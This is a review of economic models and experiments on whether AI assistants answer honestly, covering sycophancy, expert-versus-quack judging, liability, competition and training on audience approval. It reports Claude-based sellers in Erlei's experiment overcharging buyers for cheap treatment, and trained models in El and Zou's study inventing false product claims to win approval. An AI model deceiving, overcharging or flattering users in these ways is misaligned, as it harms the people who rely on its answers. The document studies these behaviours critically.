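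It is uncertain how well this model describes real users. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, whether people checked depended mostly on the person, which is closer to checking at a constant rate than to checking surprising answers more often. But the researchers didn't measure how surprising each answer was. Bold answers are a sign of reliability in this model, so a user who only wanted a good estimate would check them less. Cheng and Reshidi show that checking them more is rational when more is at stake, for instance when people are blamed for a mistake only if they depart from usual practice. They also assume that users know how the company has trained its AI model to distort its answers, which ordinary users don't know.

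Without feedback, sources in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model agree with users instead of exaggerating, mainly because the model's reports are yes or no. A perfectly informed source names the likelier option more often than a poorly informed one does, but its numerical estimates also vary more. The same employee could therefore get an agreeable answer about whether the rent is deductible and an exaggerated one about how much the deduction will save.

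### Choosing between an expert and a quack

Users who compare two answers may need less knowledge than those who judge a single answer. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who hears from an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing, both of whom want to be picked. The model's main application is preference training, where a rater chooses between an assistant that has the relevant information and one that has to guess.

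In one model, an expert and a quack each give a number to a judge, who tries to pick the expert. The truth is equally likely to be any number between −1 and 1, and the judge has a hunch about it that is off by at most a known margin, say 0.5. In the best equilibrium for the judge, the expert tells the truth and the quack picks a number at random. About 58% of the time, the quack's number is more than 0.5 from the judge's hunch, so the judge can identify the quack. The rest of the time, both answers are plausible and equally likely to be the expert's. Overall, the judge picks the expert about 79% of the time.

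This equilibrium depends on how the judge breaks ties. Answers near the middle of the range look plausible more often because they are more likely to fall within 0.5 of the hunch. An answer of 0 looks plausible half the time, but an answer of 1 only a quarter of the time. To stop the quack from always answering near the middle, the judge has to favour the more extreme of two plausible answers, meaning the one that was less likely beforehand to look plausible. Under one rule that works, an answer of 1 or −1 wins 83% of its ties, while a tie between two answers near 0 is almost even. This does not hurt the judge, because in a tie both speakers are equally likely to be the expert.

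If the judge tosses a coin instead, the quack does best by always answering 0. The judge then picks the expert 75% of the time. This arrangement can't last, because a judge who noticed the pattern would stop trusting answers of 0.

A judge who breaks ties towards the more expected answer does much worse. The quack still answers 0 and now wins whenever that looks plausible, so the judge picks the expert only half the time. The expert also has less reason to be honest, because answering 0 improves the expert's chance of being picked if the true number lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

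Real users seem closer to this last judge than to the one the equilibrium requires. Most participants in *'Identify the Expert'* picked the adviser who agreed with them more often, and the raters whose choices Sharma and colleagues analysed also favoured agreement. These people may not have thought the two options equally credible, so these results don't directly test how they break ties. But nothing in the evidence suggests that they reward the less expected answer. A company could instruct paid raters to reward it, but would struggle to get all the ordinary users who rate answers to do the same.

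Reputation also changes how a quack behaves. If the judge starts out 60% sure that one speaker is the expert, but that speaker is a quack, the speaker gives only answers from the middle two thirds of the range, while a rival quack still uses the whole range. Hörner and Onuchic therefore expect a trusted assistant that lacks the facts to make up safer and more agreeable answers than an unknown one would.

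### Liability and repeat custom

Buyers of credence goods can't judge their quality even after use, so these markets often rely on something other than buyers' judgement. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran experiments in which AI sellers competed for human buyers. Each buyer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem and didn't know which. Solving it was worth 10 points. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and fixed only small problems, while a thorough one cost 6 and fixed both. Buyers could instead leave the market with 1.6 points.

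The AI sellers ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and were instructed to maximise their own earnings. When no rule stopped them, they gave every buyer the cheap treatment and charged the price of the thorough one. In one version that price was 5 points, so buyers earned 0 points on average (0.5 × 10 − 5) and were better off leaving. Between 44 and 50% of buyers approached an AI seller, compared with 66% in a separate market with human sellers, most of whom treated buyers honestly.

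Under a liability rule that forced sellers to solve the problem, 77 to 78% of buyers approached a seller, whether the seller was human or AI. Liability made buyers' poor judgement of quality matter much less, though the AI sellers still overcharged. The experiment applied the rule automatically, but in real life someone has to notice that the advice was wrong and prove it. An employee whose tax return is never audited, for example, will not notice the error and so cannot prove it.

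In further experiments, human sellers could hand their decisions to an AI and choose its goal. Sellers whose AI aimed for the greatest total benefit outcompeted the selfish ones when buyers could see that goal, but the improvement disappeared when buyers couldn't see it. Buyers knew the stated goal was real, whereas users of an assistant have to trust what the company says about how it trained the model.

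The hope of repeat custom can also encourage quality. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model firms that buy answers from AI companies and resell them, and that can pay to verify the answers first. A customer who gets a hallucination (an answer the AI has made up) notices and leaves for good. Verifying is worth its cost to the firm if

cost ≤ patience × reduction in the chance of a hallucination × value of future profits,

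where patience, a number from 0 to just under 1, is how much the firm values next period's profit compared with today's. A firm that doesn't expect customers to return verifies nothing.

If verification cuts the chance of a hallucination from 20% to 10%, a customer is worth $50 in future profit and the firm's discount factor is 0.95, the firm will spend up to $4.75 per period on verification. If customers notice only one hallucination in ten and are still worth $50, the limit falls to about 48 cents. The firm also needs a profit margin to have this incentive, because if competition pushed the price down to cost, it would lose no profit when a customer left.

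Iyidogan and Ozkes find that firms verify more and charge more when a larger share of customers has a lot to lose from a wrong answer, as in law and medicine. That prediction depends on those customers noticing mistakes. A lawyer who looks up every case will notice an invented one, but a patient may not notice a wrong dose.

### Rival companies with different aims

Competition might help users even if no company shares their goals. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give the example of a doctor choosing among medical AI models, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each model favours good treatment but also its sponsor's drugs. A prescription for one company's drug is a sale lost to the others, so these biases cancel out when averaged across the companies, leaving the doctor's own goal.

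Collina and colleagues call this condition market alignment. It holds with an error of ε if some weighted average of the companies' goals, plus a constant, is always within ε of the user's goal, where all goals are scored from 0 to 1. They prove that a user who can work out which model will serve them best, and uses only that one, does at most 2ε worse in equilibrium than they would with a model that shares their goal perfectly.

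The proof works by contradiction. If the user were doing worse than the result guarantees, any company could win them over by offering the perfectly aligned model. In equilibrium no company wants to, so each must like the current outcome at least as much. But the weighted average of the companies' goals is almost the same as the user's goal, and the user would be clearly better off with the aligned model. At least one company must therefore prefer to offer it, which contradicts the equilibrium.

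Both assumptions are hard to satisfy for ordinary users of assistants. The user has to know how well each model will serve them on average, which people judge badly. The companies' biases also have to differ. If every company gains from flattery that does nothing for the user, averaging doesn't remove that shared bias. If flattery were worth an extra 0.2 to each company, ε could be as large as 0.1, and the guarantee would fall by 0.2.

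Collina and colleagues tested how easily a mixture of AI models can match a person's goal. They had 100 differently prompted versions of a model rate films, then looked for the weighted mixture closest to the average human ratings. The best mixture's error was 71 to 75% smaller than that of the best single version, while a simple average did worse than that version. This supports the idea that differing biases can cancel out, but it doesn't show that users can find the best model, because the researchers used the human ratings to choose the weights.

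Collina and colleagues also allow for users who make random mistakes. In one version, the user consults every model and is more likely to pick better options, but doesn't always pick the best. The loss from this randomness is at most the logarithm of the number of options, divided by a measure of how consistently the user chooses. With two options and a consistency of 10, that is about 0.07. This bound covers only random slips in the final choice, so it doesn't account for users who mistake agreement for accuracy.

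*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the argument to many users with different goals. If a similar condition holds and companies can tailor their models to each person, every user does as well as they would with a fully aligned model. But companies can also use this tailoring to flatter each user.

Theories that predict better outcomes for users also tend to assume that users can observe more. Hörner and Onuchic's model is an exception, since its judge has only a rough hunch, but the judge has to break ties in an unusual way.

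| Model | What users observe | What companies or speakers want | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentzkow and Shapiro | A report, and sometimes the truth later | A reputation for accuracy | Agreement with the audience, unless the truth comes out often enough |
| Cheng and Reshidi, constant checking | An estimate, and the truth when they check | To look as reliable as advertised | Exaggeration |
| Cheng and Reshidi, more checking of surprises | An estimate, and the truth when they check | To look as reliable as advertised | Sycophancy for some answers |
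| Hörner and Onuchic | Two answers and their own hunch | To be picked | An honest expert, if ties favour the less expected answer |
| Iyidogan and Ozkes | Every hallucination | Profitable repeat custom | Verification, especially where stakes are high |
| Collina and colleagues | How well each model will serve them on average | Different things, with biases that cancel out | Almost as good as a perfectly aligned model |

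### Training models to win an audience

None of these theories involves training a real language model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small ones, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models first wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o mini, playing 20 different people, chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the simulated audience's stated reasons.

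The researchers used GPT-4o to look for false or misleading claims in the messages. The table shows results for the version that learned from the audience's reasons. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the original exceeded 50%.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | Messages with false claims, before | Messages with false claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|
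| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, despite instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. Some of the increases were tiny, such as about four more sales pitches with false claims from Qwen in a test of 1,024 products. The increase for Qwen's social media posts was much larger, from about 17 to 49.

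The paper's abstract overstates the link between winning and deceiving because it pairs gains and harms from different models or training methods. Llama's sales pitches gained almost six points while false claims rose by only 0.3 points, so new falsehoods can explain very little of the improvement. When El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches from the original and trained Llama models, people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive to people, but it doesn't show that people were responding to false claims.

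The simulated audience judged the messages without seeing the original product descriptions or news stories, so it had little chance of catching an invented detail. Even so, Llama's social media posts became more popular and more truthful. An audience that can't check facts doesn't always make a model less truthful, but it does little to discourage falsehood.
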